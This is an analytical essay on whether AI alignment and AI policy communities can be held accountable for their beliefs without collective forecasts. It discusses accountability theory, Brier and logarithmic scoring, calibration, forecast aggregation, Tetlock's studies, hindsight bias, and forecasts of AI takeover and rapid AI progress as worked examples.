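# Can research communities be held accountable for their beliefs without collective forecasts? The case of AI alignment and AI policy

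## What accountability for beliefs requires, and how forecasts are scored

Epistemic accountability means being answerable to others for what one believed or asserted, by a known standard and with some consequence for error. Individual researchers are held accountable when colleagues check their proofs, repeat their experiments and remember their bad predictions. It is less clear how a whole research community could be held accountable. Two overlapping communities face this problem. AI alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the goals that humans intend, and AI policy researchers study what governments and companies should do about AI. Both communities have argued for years about when very capable systems will arrive and how dangerous they will be, largely in essays, talks and conversation, but they have seldom written down what each group as a whole expected.

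One proposed remedy is an aggregate forecast, which is a single number or distribution computed from many people's forecasts of the same question, such as their median. Supporters argue that without one, nobody can tell afterwards whether the community was wrong. Others reply that published arguments, peer criticism and individual track records already make this possible, and some think a collective number would mislead more than it informed. Judging between these views requires knowing what accountability consists of and how forecasts are scored.

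### An example: "high risk" within three years

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. In November 2026, he told an audience in Toronto that there is a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* for Forbes Australia.

It is hard to name an outcome that would show the sentence was wrong. If no takeover has happened by the end of 2029, Christiano could fairly answer that a high risk is not a certainty, and that if "high" meant 30%, three years without a takeover was the more likely result. A takeover would support the sentence, but it would equally support a claim of a "real" or "non-negligible" risk.

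The rest of the lecture was more exact. Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He put the risk at roughly "something like a coin flip" over the three years if AI development continues as rapidly as possible. In an interview published a week later, he called the danger over the next year "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers push ahead without precautions that slow them down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

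The coin flip is a conditional forecast, a probability for an outcome given that some other event or policy occurs. If governments slow AI development, as Christiano hopes they will, the condition won't be met and the forecast can't be scored. The 10% doesn't depend on that condition, but there is no agreed test of when a takeover has happened. The news reported the bare sentence, which is the only one of these statements that cannot be scored at all.

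If several hundred alignment researchers had each entered a probability in the same week, using one written definition of takeover and one closing date, readers could see whether Christiano's estimate was typical of the field or far from typical. Asking the same people again a year later would show how much their estimates had changed. Three years without a takeover would not prove the median wrong, as the arithmetic below shows, but people could check the record if anyone later described the group as calmer or more alarmed than it had been.

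### The parts of accountability

The most useful general account of accountability comes from the study of government. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), written to provide a test for whether European Union officials are accountable, defines the term narrowly as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify some conduct. The forum, which may be a parliament, a court, a journalist or a body of professional peers, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and they need only be possible, even if the forum never imposes them.

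This definition also implies that the forum has a record of the conduct and a standard to judge it by. Accountability therefore requires five things: someone answerable, a forum, a standard, a record and a possible consequence. Bovens treats transparency as a precondition of accountability but not sufficient for it, because publishing information does not oblige any particular forum to examine it. A field that argues on public websites is transparent in this sense but may not be accountable to anyone.

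Bovens was writing about conduct, but people do not usually choose their beliefs. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen, in *Epistemic Norms and Epistemic Accountability* (2018), deals with this by separating accountability from blame. To hold someone epistemically accountable is to give less credence to what they say, be less willing to inquire with them, and let them notice this loss of trust. Kauppinen compares this to deducting credibility points, which can be fair even where blame would not be, since a person raised among bad reasoners may be unreliable through no fault of their own.

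Kauppinen gives the example of Speculative Sam, who announces in a pub that Russia will attack Ukraine with its full force before the winter is over. When pressed for evidence, Sam has nothing that everyone else at the table does not also know. He deserves to lose credibility at that moment, before anyone learns what Russia will do. Russia did invade in February 2022, and if Sam had been speaking that winter, his prediction would have come true, but his evidence would have been no better. A standard for beliefs can therefore assess a person's reasons or the outcome, and these can lead to different judgments of a single case. The judgments differ less as cases accumulate, because luck evens out over a long series.

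Kauppinen also distinguishes norms, which people are accountable for following, from mere measures of better and worse. Apples, for example, can be graded by colour without being accountable for it. A numerical score for forecasts is by itself only a measure. It becomes part of holding someone accountable once that person's standing depends on it.

A debate about AI that leaves no record of what the group expected still has many forums, including funders, legislators, reporters and rival researchers. It can also have consequences, since any of these can stop listening. But without the record, two other conditions of accountability fail. There is no fixed standard, because after the event each critic can choose which old quotation to test and how to interpret it. Nor is anyone clearly answerable, because "the alignment community" is a name for people who expected quite different things, and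 each can say that somebody else made the error.

Bovens calls the second difficulty the problem of many hands, and lists four ways to address it. A forum can hold responsible the organisation as a single body, its head, any member on behalf of all, or each member for their own contribution. A research community has no head to hold responsible. Holding any one member responsible for everyone's errors is unjust except in small, close-knit bodies, as Bovens says of public agencies. Holding each person to their own words is the fairest method, and it requires individual records but no collective forecast. Aggregating forecasts is an attempt to hold the community responsible as a single body. It gives a loose group something like a corporate position, which can then prove accurate or inaccurate.

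### Scoring a probability

A forecast can't be scored without resolution criteria, which are rules, fixed in advance, for deciding which outcome occurred. For Christiano's claim, the criteria would have to include a closing date, a test for whether AI systems "call the shots", and a person or panel to apply the test. They would also have to cover partial cases, such as an AI system controlling one country's power grid for a month. Otherwise, the community would decide afterwards whether such a case counted, based on which answer it preferred.

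The most common way to score a forecast once the outcome is known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 20% scores 0.64 if the event happens, because (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, and 0.04 if it does not. Saying 50% every time always scores 0.25, while picking probabilities at random scores about 0.33 on average, as the forecasting platform Metaculus points out in an analysis of its own AI questions.

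Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised the score for the US Weather Bureau. Forecasters there had a complaint about earlier scoring systems: it was often easier to work out which forecast would please the system than to work out the weather. Brier wanted a score that gave them no reason to write down anything except what they thought. (The original version adds up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, and so runs from 0 to 2, double the modern scale.)

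Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome makes honesty the forecaster's best strategy. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 30% and states a probability p, the expected penalty is 0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p², which simplifies to 0.21 + (p − 0.3)². This is lowest when p is 0.3, the forecaster's actual belief. Without the square, the expected penalty would be 0.3(1 − p) + 0.7p, or 0.3 + 0.4p, and the forecaster would do best by saying that rain is impossible.

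A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they state their true beliefs. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give the general condition. If S(P, Q) is the average penalty for stating P when the outcome follows Q, then S is proper when S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper when the two sides are equal only if P = Q. Many rules satisfy this, including the Brier score and its main alternative, the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

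| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

The choice of scoring rule matters most for rare disasters. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance and one who gave it 0.01% get almost the same Brier score (0.98 and 1.00), but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scoring rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. A community that cares about small probabilities of very bad outcomes therefore has to decide, before it sees the results, which errors it minds most.

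### Calibration, and why it is not enough

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days they gave a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other probability they use. When people ask whether someone's probabilities mean anything, they are usually asking about calibration.

A forecaster can also be well calibrated and useless. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) imagine a place where it rains every second day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0 and 0.25. A third forecaster, who says 75% before each wet day and 25% before each dry one, is badly calibrated but scores 0.0625, much better than the one who always says 50%. Foster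 and Hart show that the Brier score is the sum of the calibration error and a "refinement" score, which measures how mixed the outcomes are among days that got the same forecast. Expertise shows up in the refinement score. Foster and Rakesh Vohra had shown in 1998 that a suitable procedure can produce calibrated forecasts whatever the weather does, without any knowledge of weather.

Calibration errors are easy to correct, but only for a reader who has a series of the forecaster's past forecasts. If rain fell on only 40% of the days to which a forecaster gave 70%, a reader can treat that forecaster's next "70%" as 40% and still benefit from the forecaster's ability to distinguish days when rain is more likely from days when it is less likely. Brier drew a similar lesson from 85 rain forecasts whose stated probabilities tracked the observed frequency of rain but needed rescaling.

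### From one forecast to many

A single outcome is usually weak evidence about which of two forecasters to trust. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. If it happens, that would not refute Erdil's forecast, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. The outcome would still be some evidence. If Kokotajlo's figure is taken as exactly 50%, the event is 2.5 times as probable on his view as on Erdil's, and its failure to happen before 2029 is 1.6 times as probable on Erdil's view as on his. Someone who initially trusted the two equally should shift modestly towards the one whose forecast made the outcome more probable.

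The shift is even smaller for small probabilities. If no takeover occurs in the year after Christiano's interview, Christiano will have given that outcome a 90% probability, and someone who put the chance of takeover at 1% will have given it 99%. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.1, so the outcome would be close to no evidence for the lower estimate over Christiano's.

A long series of forecasts can show that a forecaster's probabilities are wrong, even if no single forecast is refuted. Suppose someone makes ten forecasts of 20% on unrelated questions. About two of the events should happen, but four or more will happen 12% of the time by luck alone, so four would not be strong evidence of error. With twenty such forecasts, the chance that eight or more come true is about 3%. With a hundred, the chance of forty or more is below one in ten thousand, so that record would show that the forecaster's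 20% estimates were too low overall.

Real series are seldom so long. When Metaculus examined its record on AI, it had 64 yes-or-no questions with known answers. It ran a simulation to see how far luck could move the score, assuming that the crowd's probabilities were exactly right and drawing imaginary outcomes from them many times. Nearly a quarter of the time, this perfectly calibrated crowd scored worse than the real one had. The simulation also assumed that the questions resolved independently, which understates the effect of luck. Many AI questions depend on the pace of progress, and one surprise about it can shift dozens of answers the same way. A hundred such questions may provide only as much evidence as ten independent ones. Recruiting more forecasters does not help, because a thousand researchers who answer one question are still scored against a single outcome.

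### Combining forecasts

There are several ways to combine many forecasts into one, and they give different answers. Suppose three people put the chance of an event at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. The median is 0.4 and the average is 0.5. A third method averages the log odds. Odds are the probability of the event divided by the probability of its absence, here 0.25, 0.67 and 9. Averaging their logarithms and converting back gives a probability of 0.53. If the most confident person moves from 0.9 to 0.99, the median stays at 0.4, the average rises to 0.53, and the log-odds figure rises to 0.72. Metaculus uses a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts for its basic community figure. It also publishes a second figure that gives more weight to people with better records and moves the result away from 50%.

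Forecasters disagree about whether to combine forecasts by averaging the probabilities or their log odds. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who say 1% and 10% to a listener who cannot tell which to believe. If each is equally likely to be the one to trust, the answer is the average of the two probabilities, 5.5%. Averaging the log odds gives 3.2%. Those who prefer log odds think that ordinary averaging throws away the information in a very confident forecast, because moving from 1% to one in a million hardly changes the average, though it is an enormous change of opinion. The gap becomes serious when experts are far apart. If one says 50% and another says one in a million, the average probability is 25% and the log-odds figure is 0.1%. For a catastrophe, 25% is an emergency and 0.1% might pass for background risk, so a community that chose its method after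 seeing the results would be choosing its conclusion.

The ordinary average has one property that the others lack, and it explains much of the appeal of collective forecasts. The squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the spread of their forecasts, where spread means the average squared distance from the group's own average. With forecasts pᵢ, their average p̄ and the outcome y:

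(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The proof is to write each person's error as (pᵢ − p̄) + (p̄ − y) and square it. The cross terms cancel when summed over the group, because differences from an average add up to zero.

Suppose the event in the example happens, so that the outcome is 1. The three squared errors are 0.64, 0.36 and 0.01, and their average is 0.337. The squared distances from the group's average forecast of 0.5 are 0.09, 0.01 and 0.16, which average 0.087. Subtracting the second average from the first gives 0.25, which is the Brier score of a forecast of 0.5. The median forecast would have scored 0.36, slightly worse than the members' average score.

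The average can therefore never score worse than its members do on average. But an individual can still beat the group, as the person who said 0.9 easily did, and the group can still score badly. If all three had said 0.2, the spread would have been zero and the group would have scored 0.64, the same as each member. Widening the spread around the same average worsens the members' average score without changing the group's. The bigger problem for accountability is that a record of only the group's forecast omits how each member did. In this example, it would show a respectable score for a probability of 0.5, which none of the three gave, and no sign that one member scored 0.64.

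Expert surveys, forecasting tournaments and consensus reports differ in what they record and how far it can be scored. An expert survey is a questionnaire that collects specialists' estimates, usually once and without scoring them. It can preserve every individual answer, but many of its questions may lack resolution criteria. In a forecasting tournament, people forecast the same questions and the organisers score the forecasts once the answers are known. A tournament therefore provides both a record of beliefs and a standard for judging them, but it leaves out questions that nobody can resolve in time. A consensus report is an assessment in which appointed experts agree on a text about the state of knowledge. It gives a forum an identifiable body to question, but it doesn't record the individual estimates separately, and readers can score it only where it attaches probabilities to its wording,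 as some reports do.

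## The case for a recorded collective forecast

In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) complained that academic institutions reward researchers for being popular rather than for being right. Reviewers award publications, grants and tenure according to what insiders think today, whether or not the ideas later prove correct. A researcher who backs an unpopular theory may lose an academic career before the theory is proved right. Hanson thought the damage was worst where science bears on public policy, as in the debates of the time over missile defence and the greenhouse effect. In such debates, he argued, the media favour scientists who exaggerate, each side accuses the other of bias, and the public never finds out what the relevant experts collectively believe.

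Hanson's remedy, which he called "idea futures", was a betting market on each disputed question. The current odds would serve as the public record of expert opinion, and anyone who thought them wrong could expect to make money by placing bets that corrected them. Wagers on scientific disputes have a long history. Around 1651, chemical physicians, whom the medical schools had shut out, challenged the established doctors to a bet of 300 florins. The two sides would divide several hundred sick poor people by lot, treat half each and compare the number of deaths.

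### How the market would work

An author writes a set of answers to a question so that only one can be true, and a judging organisation agrees to choose among them later. The set can include "too vague to judge". Hanson's simplest example is whether it will rain on Monday. A bank sells a pair of coupons for $10. One pays $10 if it rains, and the other pays $10 if it does not. The bank takes no risk because it will pay out on exactly one of them.

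People then trade the coupons. If the rain coupon sells for $3.20, the price implies a 32% chance of rain. Someone who believes the chance is 50% expects each coupon to pay $5 on average, so they buy, which pushes the price up. Someone who believes the chance is 10% sells, which pushes the price down.

When the date arrives, the judges take a fee out of the stakes, study the question and divide 100% among the possible answers. If they give 98% to rain, each rain coupon is worth 98% of its full value. The fee reduces the value of every coupon, so traders have a reason to sell before the verdict, and Hanson expected traders to leave most markets as opinion converged. Some markets would be too small to pay a judge. With $10 at stake and a 10% limit on fees, the judges would get $1, but a meteorologist might charge $5. Hanson's solution is to gamble the $10 on a one-in-five chance of $50. If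 the gamble succeeds, 10% of the pot pays the meteorologist. If it fails, the coupons are worthless, so no verdict is needed.

Hanson applied this to Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930, three decades before geologists began to take the theory seriously. Wegener could have opened a market for a panel of geologists to judge a century later, and offered a small bet at odds that implied a 20% chance of vindication. Geologists who called the theory impossible would have had to bet against him or leave the estimate at 20%. The market would have recorded their profession's opinion as a number that later geologists could compare with what happened.

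The scheme would also keep a register of public trades, from which anyone could calculate how well each person's bets had done. Hanson (1995) conceded in *Reply to Comments on Could Gambling Save Science* that it is an open question whether the scheme would be worth the effort of wording and judging so many questions. The central idea does not depend on money, since a forecasting tournament with a proper scoring rule also produces a public number and gives people a reason to be honest.

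### What Tetlock found when he kept score

Hanson argued mainly from incentives, while the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting data on whether experts' predictions came true. He published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Collins's summary of the book, also titled *Expert Political judgment*, describes the basic method. Each expert saw three possible outcomes for a political or economic question, such as whether a government would lose ground, hold its position or grow stronger at the next election. The expert rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made about 28,000 predictions.

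The average expert in Tetlock's study did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than an extrapolation rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat all the human groups. The better forecasters differed from the worse in their style of thinking, not in their qualifications, political views or access to classified information. The group Tetlock called hedgehogs tended to apply a single analytical tool everywhere, were the most likely to call an outcome certain or impossible, and did worse than chance. The foxes, who drew on many sources and often said "maybe", beat chance and sometimes beat the extrapolation rule. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, notes in its summary of Tetlock's book that the media nevertheless tend to seek out hedgehogs. This fits Hanson's suspicion that attention goes to the wrong people, and nobody could have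 shown it without scoring the forecasts.

These results are for individual experts, and pooling their answers might have produced more accurate forecasts than the average expert's. Later tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies found individuals who forecast much better.

*Forecasting tournaments* (2014), a later paper by Tetlock and colleagues, reports that failed predictions rarely shook the experts' theories. Suppose an expert predicted that a government would fall within five years, and it survived. The expert could say that the forecast was almost right because a coup nearly succeeded in the third year, that it was early because the government will fall eventually, or that it applied only if foreign sanctions continued, which they did not.

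Any of these defences can be true. A coup that nearly succeeds is some evidence that a government was weak, and a conditional forecast is untested if its condition never held. But experts use these defences selectively. *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses* (Tetlock, 1998) found that experts, especially those with a strong need for closure and simplicity, embraced the idea that history had nearly gone another way when it helped them defend a failed forecast.

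Vague wording can make even these defences unnecessary. "Might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on the context, so someone who uses the phrase has little to explain afterwards. People can still claim a near miss after making a numerical forecast with a closing date, but readers can count how often the same person has needed that excuse.

### Why memory cannot replace a record

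Baruch Fischhoff's experiments, first published in 1975 and reprinted in a medical journal as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), give reason to doubt that colleagues will accurately remember what an expert used to say. Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been, given the facts in the account. One group did not learn the outcome. Each of four other groups read an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as true, so three of these groups received a false ending.

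| Outcome of the war | Average estimate, outcome unknown | Average estimate by those who read that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events and several groups of students. The reported outcome seemed more likely in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won gave more weight to the fact that British officers had learned caution from early defeats.

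In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students who had read an outcome to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates for that outcome still averaged 9.2 points higher than those of students who had not read it. In a third, students who had read an outcome guessed what others had answered without knowing it, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. The third result matters most for accountability because a forum has to judge what other people could have known at the time.

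An error of this size can noticeably change a score. A forecaster who gave 30% to an event that then happened has a Brier score of 0.49. If everyone remembers the forecast as 39%, the score falls to 0.37.

Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested people's memory of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Israeli students gave probabilities for 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting with Mao. Weeks or months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to reproduce their numbers. Among students whose errors leaned one way, about three-quarters remembered probabilities that were too high for events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% remembered probabilities that were too low, which is not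 clearly different from chance. Students who had made no forecast and only reconstructed what they would have said showed much the same pattern, so stating a number in advance did little to protect people from the bias.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public catalogue of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. Writing predictions down may also not reduce the feeling of having known all along. Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, reports a 2026 study by Hartmut Blank and colleagues of 351 researchers who presented posters at conferences. Whether they had registered their research questions and analysis plans in advance was unrelated to how expected the results seemed to them afterwards (the correlation was −0.01). A record is still useful because other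 people can look it up, and that would be true even if hindsight bias were smaller than Fischhoff found.

### Blame when nobody keeps score

Critics have judged US intelligence agencies largely by outcomes. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they said that analysts had failed to link the available pieces of evidence. When the weapons of mass destruction that analysts had expected in Iraq turned out not to exist, critics said that analysts had seen too many links. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call this alternation "accountability ping-pong".

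Blame of this kind can change how readily analysts raise an alarm without improving their ability to tell real threats from false ones. Suppose an agency studies 100 governments that will collapse and 100 that will not, and the evidence about the two groups overlaps. If the agency raises the alarm at weak signs, it might catch 84 collapses but raise 50 false alarms. If it waits for strong signs, it might catch only 50 collapses but raise 16 false alarms. (These figures assume that the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve in each group, with the centres one standard deviation apart.) The agency is equally skilled in both cases and makes 66 errors in each. Critics who punish the latest error can keep pushing it from one approach to the other.

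More skilful analysts would predict more collapses and raise fewer false alarms, but outsiders cannot tell whether this is happening unless somebody records and scores the forecasts. The agencies had never done this systematically, as Friedman (2013) observed in *Assessing estimative accuracy*, even though they complained about receiving too little credit.

Analysts who expect unfair blame have good reason to be vague. Tetlock and Mellers invented a typical estimate, which says that North Korea will "quite likely" continue its threats but that a change of leader raises the possibility of sharp shifts towards either confrontation or conciliation. An analyst who wrote this could claim foresight whether North Korea carried on as before, attacked Seoul, reformed its economy or overthrew its leaders.

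Numerical forecasts would also help separate factual judgements from values. An analyst who thinks a missed attack is much worse than a false alarm may be tempted to exaggerate the probability of an attack. A proper scoring rule discourages this, because exaggerating worsens the analyst's expected score. Politicians can decide separately how much more they want to avoid a missed attack than a false alarm. Tetlock and Mellers did not know how much keeping score would improve the agencies' accuracy, and they called their curves illustrating the gain speculative.

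AI researchers who warn of catastrophe could face the same alternating criticism. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, critics can say the researchers raised a false alarm. If a catastrophe happens, critics can say the warnings were too vague to act on. Nobody can properly assess either criticism without a record of how likely the researchers thought a catastrophe was, and by when.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

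In 2008 Hanson debated the future of AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson's earlier proposal might have helped to settle their dispute. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve its own design might go from modest ability to far beyond human level, perhaps in weeks or less, and that a single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. This scenario became known as "FOOM". Hanson expected improvements to come from many sources and spread through the economy, so that no project would get that far ahead. He also thought that computer emulations of human brains might well come before other forms of human-level AI.

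Yudkowsky and Hanson can each cite later events in their favour. Yudkowsky can say that general learning methods produced powerful AI while brain emulation remained far off, and that Hanson had underrated what a few general ideas could do. Hanson can say that progress took years of growing investment by several rival companies, rather than one sudden leap by a small team. Both can cite large language models, which learn many skills through one general method, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest, but learn them from an enormous stock of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge.

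Yudkowsky and Hanson can also both say that the real test has not come yet, since Yudkowsky's scenario concerned AI that redesigns itself and Hanson's emulations may still arrive. Both may be sincere in this "merely early" defence. The text of the debate cannot settle the matter, because neither man specified in it how much each observation should count, or by what date a missing event should count against either side.

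Yudkowsky later claimed that he "came off better than Robin Hanson" when judged by how history went. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, objects that their debate provides no track record. The post argues that a real track record requires forecasts registered in advance, outcomes clear enough that everyone agrees whether they happened, numerical probabilities, and enough cases to rule out luck or cherry-picking. It also cites Christiano, who reviewed the debate and found that Hanson looked bad in hindsight on some points, but that several of Yudkowsky's statements also seemed wrong.

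Yudkowsky was well aware of hindsight bias and described the Gurkha experiment in his essay *Hindsight bias*. But he thought that naming particular years for AI milestones harmed clear thinking, and he feared that his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions. He did agree to bets with Christiano and with the economist Bryan Caplan, which gave other people something definite to check.

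Yudkowsky's defenders agreed with his critics that explicit probabilities would have made the 2008 debate more useful, since readers cannot tell whether "unlikely" means 30%, 5% or 0.1%. But they thought people's reasoning could be judged without such numbers. One of them guessed that a hundred forecasts about narrow AI benchmarks would supply only 1% to 10% of the evidence about how well someone reasons about general AI. The rest would come from the person's arguments and from how well their picture of the world fitted later events.

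This reply has force, because someone can reason badly and still guess correctly, like the man in the pub who predicted a Russian attack. Still, careful readers of the 2008 arguments disagreed about who had done better. If Hanson and Yudkowsky had put probabilities on, say, ten dated outcomes, readers could at least have seen which events the two disagreed about. Nearly identical probabilities would have shown that the next decade or two could not test their disagreement.

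### From individual records to a collective one

Individual forecasts would have been enough to compare Hanson with Yudkowsky. A community is harder to judge because people can choose afterwards which of its members to quote. Suppose 1,000 researchers each answer ten unrelated yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. Any particular person has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but there is a 62% chance that at least one of them will. If someone did, the community's supporters could quote that person as proof that the field foresaw events, while its critics could quote someone who got nearly everything wrong. Both quotations would be genuine, even though all the researchers were guessing.

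An aggregate forecast that the community publishes in advance removes this choice. So does a complete set of individual forecasts, if the community has already decided whose forecasts to include and how to combine them. A collection of essays and interviews by whoever chose to speak leaves the choice open. The claim to test is therefore that nobody can hold a research community accountable for its beliefs without a collective record made in advance, because people can otherwise pick individuals' statements afterwards to suit any outcome.

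## The case that a community can be accountable without one

Most geologists changed their minds about continental drift in the 1960s without ever having kept a running estimate of the chance that Wegener was right. People who think a research community can be accountable for its beliefs without a collective forecast can cite cases like this. They argue that criticism can correct a community's beliefs, that belief may be the wrong thing to score, and that individuals leave records of their own.

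### Correction by criticism

The philosopher Helen Longino argued in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that science owes its objectivity less to the care of individual scientists than to the criticism they face from one another. She set four conditions for that criticism to be effective:

- Researchers have recognised places to publish criticism, and colleagues value it alongside original research.
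- The community responds, so that its views change over time.
- Critics can appeal to public standards that both sides accept.
- Members share intellectual authority equally, so that no view wins because of who holds it. (Longino later allowed for differences in expertise.)

None of these conditions requires a forecast. A field that meets them has a forum and a standard, and a researcher whose claim fails under criticism loses colleagues' support.

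Longino's conditions concern how a community argues. In 1970, Imre Lakatos proposed a test of whether its theories are doing well. Scientists seldom abandon a theory over one failed prediction, and Lakatos thought they were often right not to. In his account, members of a research programme protect a hard core of assumptions and adjust the auxiliary hypotheses around it when something goes wrong. The programme is progressing if the adjustments lead to predictions of new facts and some of these predictions come true. It is degenerating if the adjustments only explain away old failures. Lakatos contrasted Newton's followers, who predicted the return of Halley's comet, with Marxists who explained afterwards why the revolution had come in backward Russia and not in the most industrial countries.

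The AI Futures Project, a small group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, grew out of the alignment community and studies how much time remains to solve the alignment problem. In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described in detail how AI might become superhuman by the end of 2027. The hard core of the programme is the claim that AI that can do AI research will speed up the creation of better AI. The adjustable part is a mathematical model of how fast this will happen.

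The group does fairly well on Longino's conditions. It invited rivals to counter its scenario and planned prizes for the best alternatives. It has also changed its methods in response to criticism. Its model at first relied on a measure of how long a coding task AI can complete, produced by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. By August 2026 the group had added two other methods, partly because people disagreed so strongly about how to extrapolate METR's measure (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Equality of authority is harder to judge. Survey data suggested that the benefit programmers get from AI was doubling about every 3.5 months, but Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly in deference to two researchers he respects. That may be sensible, but it is hard for an outsider to dispute a number chosen partly out of deference.

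Lakatos's test gives a mixed result. By November 2026, METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on that measure. The scenario's prediction of a speedup had been risky. A few months after the scenario appeared, a controlled trial by METR found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

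The adjustable part predicted badly. Less than three months before the November update, even the group's most aggressive model had given a probability below 4% to an acceleration that large. If METR's estimate is right, that forecast's Brier score is at least 0.92. But METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, so it is uncertain whether the acceleration was that large. Lifland and colleagues then listed possible reasons for the model's failure. Lakatos's test is whether the repairs predict anything new, and they do. All the authors now expect an AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

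Within two weeks, Tadepalli (2026) published a criticism, *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. Tadepalli had earlier written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but had grown less comfortable with that position. METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research. People who expect slow progress usually doubt the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything, because it may require data from other fields, which is slow to collect. Tadepalli also thought that extra computing power for experiments had probably caused some of the acceleration.

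This is the kind of exchange Longino had in mind, and it led the critic to revise a published view. But the two sides did not agree on a failure condition, a result that both would accept in advance as showing that one of them was wrong. Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project could agree on METR's figure and still expect very different things. The 2027 forecast, like Christiano's coin flip, is also conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown, and the AI Futures Project is urging companies to slow down.

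Paul Feyerabend similarly complained that Lakatos had set no time limit, so supporters of a degenerating programme could always say it would soon recover. Lakatos accepted that people could rationally stay with a losing programme as long as they did not deny its poor record. His test therefore requires someone to keep that record, but the record can cover one programme's predictions without including the median opinion of the whole field.

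### Claims that nobody has to believe

Scoring forecasts assumes that researchers' beliefs are what matters. Haixin Dang and Liam Kofi Bright dispute this for scientific papers in *Scientific Conclusions Need Not Be Accurate, Justified, or Believed by Their Authors* (2021). Philosophers disagree about whether people should ordinarily assert only what is true, only what they have good reason to think true, or only what they believe. Dang and Bright argue that a paper's main conclusion can break all of these rules and still be proper to publish. One of their examples is the physicist William Henry Bragg, who in the years before 1912 defended the theory that X-rays were streams of neutral particles. They treat his work as successful science that did not follow these rules.

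The argument depends on how a field divides its labour. Suppose ten teams each pursue a different approach to a problem, and each approach has an independent 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If all ten teams joined the most promising approach and raised its chance to 30%, the field would be less than half as likely to succeed. But when the teams work separately, none of them should believe that its own approach will work. If researchers could argue only for conclusions they believed, they would tend to gather on the most promising approach.

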